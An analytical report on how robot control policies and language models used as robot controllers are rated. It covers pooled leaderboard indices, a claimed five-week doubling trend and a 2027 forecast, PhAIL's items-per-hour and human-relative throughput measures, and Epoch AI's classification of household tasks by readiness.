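| Result | A outscores B on 12 of 20 tasks | C outscores B on 15 of 20 tasks | C outscores B on 11 of 20 tasks |
| Odds against B | 1.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Lead over B in points | 70 | 191 | 35 |

C ranks 120 points above A in the original results but 35 points below A after the retest, although neither A nor C has changed.

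Something similar could easily happen with real results. π0.5 is on most leaderboards, so it is a natural link between them, but its success rate on RoboChallenge was 25 points lower with shared training than with separate training for each task. An index that used only the lower figure would overrate every other policy on RoboChallenge relative to policies compared with π0.5 on other leaderboards. This is less of a problem when leaderboards share many policies, because one bad result then has less influence.

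The number of results behind each rating also matters. Playground marks language models with results from only one robot benchmark, such as GPT-6.2 Sol. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that tested rating systems on comparisons between language models. In that study, Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, was more consistent when the numbers were uneven.

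Researchers have the same problem with language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines benchmarks of different difficulty to put old and new models on one scale, and Epoch AI uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Robot ratings need such estimates even more, because robot benchmarks share fewer entrants and often run few trials.

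The policy with the highest pooled rating also may not be the best on a given test. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reports that a world action model, WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview, leads RoboDojo's simulated ranking with 36.05, ahead of entries from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The best policy at RoboDojo's launch in July scored 8.8. For someone whose work resembles RoboDojo's tasks, RoboDojo's ranking is more informative than the pooled rating.

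### Does the lead double every five weeks?

According to Playground, the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Each doubling is a gain of 120 points.

Most of the recent gain came within eight days in November, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points between them. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 317 points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so the top rating rose by only about 36 points between GPT-6 Astra's release in September and early November. At that pace, the odds would take about half a year to double, close to the older trend. The five-week figure comes from a curve fitted to a nearly flat stretch and two large jumps, so it is weak evidence of steady growth.

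The jumps themselves were probably real. XDOF, a company that builds equipment for robot research, tested both versions of Astra on its Ember-0 benchmark, which has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot and 30 trials per task. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2%. With 480 trials for each version, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 16 to 27 percentage points. XDOF ran the trials on six identical stations and had people label each step, failed grasp and collision.

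Playground also reports a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. The rise shows that progress wasn't limited to tiny leads over rivals. But a task counts only once its success rate reaches 80%, so the share can rise after an improvement from 79% to 81% but not after one from 20% to 70%. It also covers only the tasks on those five benchmarks, so it doesn't mean that robots can do 43% of household chores.

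### The forecast for 2027

The best language model now completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, Robocurve's test on real robots. Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the best model will complete about nine in ten. Each completed task would take about 3 minutes and cost $12, roughly a tenth of today's time and cost. At the slower two-year pace, the best model would complete about a quarter of the tasks.

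The cost estimate follows from the success rate. An attempt now costs about $11.50, so at a 90% success rate each completed task would cost $11.50 ÷ 0.9, or about $13. The projection doesn't require attempts to become faster or cheaper. Playground may be too pessimistic, because developers often cut prices.

The success rate is much less certain. Raising it from one in ten to nine in ten would increase the odds of success 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. If the odds of outscoring rivals doubled every five weeks, they would increase about 1,350-fold in a year. Playground's forecast therefore assumes that success on hard tasks improves much more slowly than the ratings do. This is sensible, because between the two versions of Astra, the odds of outscoring a rival rose about sixfold, while the odds of success on Ember-0 rose only about threefold.

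Just over four more improvements like the one on Ember-0 would produce the 81-fold increase, which would take less than a year at a rate of one every two months. The forecast could therefore come true, but only if such jumps continue and the hardest tasks improve as quickly as Ember-0's average did. A reason for doubt is that neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 completed a single job with a full robot body in Robots' Last Exam, as reported by 新浪科技.

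Whether the jumps continue may depend on what caused them. Language models control robots partly by writing code, and across 21 models Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between robot ratings and coding skill. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2 is rated 190 points higher. Gemini 4 Carbon, another recent model, scored much higher than its predecessor on coding but gained only 70 points as a robot controller. Playground believes that the laboratories have begun training their models specifically for robots, but says its public results can't show this. If it is right, more gains could follow as the laboratories expand this training, or progress could slow after the easiest improvements.

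Playground invites developers to have it evaluate their models, so it benefits when its index attracts attention. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but it is a reason to look at the underlying benchmarks before relying on a headline about doubling times. The five-week claim is easy to check, because if it holds, a new leader should be roughly 120 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by late December 2026.

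### PhAIL: items moved per hour

Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, in March 2026. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the company wanted to evaluate robots the way businesses assess automation. PhAIL tests one task, moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Every policy runs on the same Franka arm and two-fingered gripper.

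In a typical run, an operator puts eight items in the first bin and starts the robot, which has 30 seconds per item, or four minutes in total. The computer chooses the policy at random and doesn't tell the operator which one is running. The operator counts the items moved, and stops the run early if the robot does something unsafe, such as pushing a bin off the table. Positronic's launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, gives these results:

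| Controller | Items per hour | Items completed | Minutes between failures or human assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using their hands | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person controlling the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

The two human rows help separate the effect of the robot from that of the policy. People were four times slower when they controlled the robot remotely than when they used their hands, because of the arm, the gripper and the remote controls. π0.5 was five times slower than a person controlling the same robot. A better policy could close most of that gap without new hardware.

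The last column shows why speed alone doesn't determine whether a robot saves money. π0.5 moves 64 items an hour and needs help about 15 times. A person could move 64 items by hand in just under three minutes, so if each interruption takes someone more than about 11 seconds, helping the robot takes longer than doing its work. At that level of reliability, a company would probably lose money even if the robot were free.

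Camera placement also affected the policies. When the camera was on the opposite side from the destination bin, the first bin blocked its view, and the share of items GR00T completed fell by 22 percentage points. π0.5 was much less affected. The near-tie between them may therefore depend on the camera's position.

Positronic also found that policies did best with the objects that had the most training data. But the test used only four kinds of object, so the pattern could have other causes. Wooden spoons had by far the most data, but they may also be easier to pick up than batteries.

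### Counting failures as time

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, published newer results in May and replaced items per hour with a measure that combines speed and reliability. It starts with the average time per item, in which a failure such as dropping an item outside the workspace counts as 240 seconds. The score is then

human-relative throughput = person's average time ÷ policy's average time

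where the person controls the same robot. Suppose the person always takes 10 seconds. A policy takes 20 seconds for half of the items and drops the other half. Its average time is (20 + 240) ÷ 2 = 130 seconds, so its score is 10 ÷ 130, or 8%. If the measure ignored failures, the policy would score 50%.

The best policy's average time was about seven times the human reference, and π0.5 and GR00T were indistinguishable on every measure. People did 396 of the roughly 990 test runs. All four policies are older than the language models that now lead Playground's index, so the results are a poor guide to what the best robots of late 2026 could do at this job.

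The choice of measure changed the ranking on the same data. ACT, a small policy trained only on PhAIL's recordings, came third in human-relative throughput but first when Arkhangelskiy calculated how often a policy would place an item faster than the person did. ACT was probably quick on some items and unreliable on the rest. The time limit also matters, since a longer limit lowers the number of items per hour but lengthens the time between failures.

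Recording the time of every placement also reduces the number of trials needed to distinguish policies. For each policy, Arkhangelskiy plots the share of items placed within 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on, and measures the largest vertical gap between two policies' curves. This test distinguished ACT from GR00T with 25 runs per object and from π0.5 with 30. A test that used only success and failure would need 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs per object to detect a difference of five percentage points.

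PhAIL's low scores don't mean that picking robots in general are unprofitable. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) reports that a picking robot from the German company Sereact paid for itself in nine months at MS Direct, a Swiss logistics company. Sereact sells a complete system for this kind of work, whereas PhAIL tests publicly available models that Positronic fine-tuned using the models' standard recipes. PhAIL also covers only one job on one arm, the Franka. Positronic said in its press release, *Is Physical AI Ready?*, that it planned to add other robots from the second quarter of 2026, but the May results still came from the Franka.

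### Epoch AI: the best robot for each task

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (February 2026) reviewed company demonstrations, research papers and commercial deployments for Epoch AI. They chose five industrial, six household and three navigation tasks, and looked at the robot that did each one best, whether a humanoid, a fixed arm or a drone. They considered how reliably it worked, how fast it was compared with a person, what it cost and whether it could cope with new places and objects, which they call transfer.

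They then placed each task in one of five classes. In the lowest, "early research stage", robots have done only fragments of the task. The next is "significant limits in lab", followed by "validated in lab", which means that robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability. The top two are pilot and production deployment. Warehouse picking was in the highest class, with a reliability above 99%, because companies can design a warehouse around the robot. No household task was above the middle class:

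| Household task | Class in February 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use limited to towels and napkins |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Robot often fails on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot did dishes, storage and surfaces |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and no tests with new plants |
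| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot removed and closed the bag |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No complete pasta dish, and no learning of new recipes |

One success rate can't describe a whole chore such as laundry, because a robot that folds hotel napkins almost perfectly may still be of little use to a family. DYNA Robotics' system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence reported 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans.

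Speed was a smaller problem because robots, though two to ten times slower than people at household tasks, can work while their owners are out. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that handled laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could sell widely at about $20,000. The Figure humanoid in several of the demonstrations cost $130,000.

The method is good at showing what is possible, since a task that no robot can do gets a low rating however well robots do on other tasks. It is less helpful to a buyer, because the best laundry robot and the best bedroom robot come from different companies and nobody can buy one machine with all the abilities in the table. The evidence comes largely from companies' own demonstrations, and the classes depend on the reviewers' judgment. The reviewers put cooking below watering plants partly because they required the robot to learn new recipes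 from fewer than ten demonstrations. Cooking might have ranked higher with an easier definition.

### Household results since February

Rivière and Denain considered transfer the main obstacle to useful robots. They found evidence of transfer in tidying and laundry, mostly from Physical Intelligence, but none that Figure's robot could tidy in new places. Figure has since tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 unfamiliar homes, where robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior did so in 9%.

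Figure's result is much stronger evidence of transfer than anything the company had shown by February, and it suggests that recordings of people are very useful for training. But a 56% success rate is still far below the 90% that Rivière and Denain thought would create a large market, and a robot with that rate would fail at a daily chore about three times a week.

Their view of language models is also out of date. They expected general models such as Gemini 3 Pro to help with reasoning, such as deciding where objects belong, while specialized robot models handled the movements. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was itself controlling XDOF's two-armed robot. It spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts on Ember-0, and tied a knot in a rope.

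Spreading out a shirt is only one step in doing the laundry, and Physical Intelligence's specialized models were already folding shirts in February. The new result matters because a general language model can now handle some soft materials, which makes the old division between thinking and moving much less clear. Laundry still doesn't qualify for pilot deployment, which requires robots to work in real homes or businesses. The low rating for kitchen cleaning still looks about right, since language models rarely got even one dish into the dishwasher rack in Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test.
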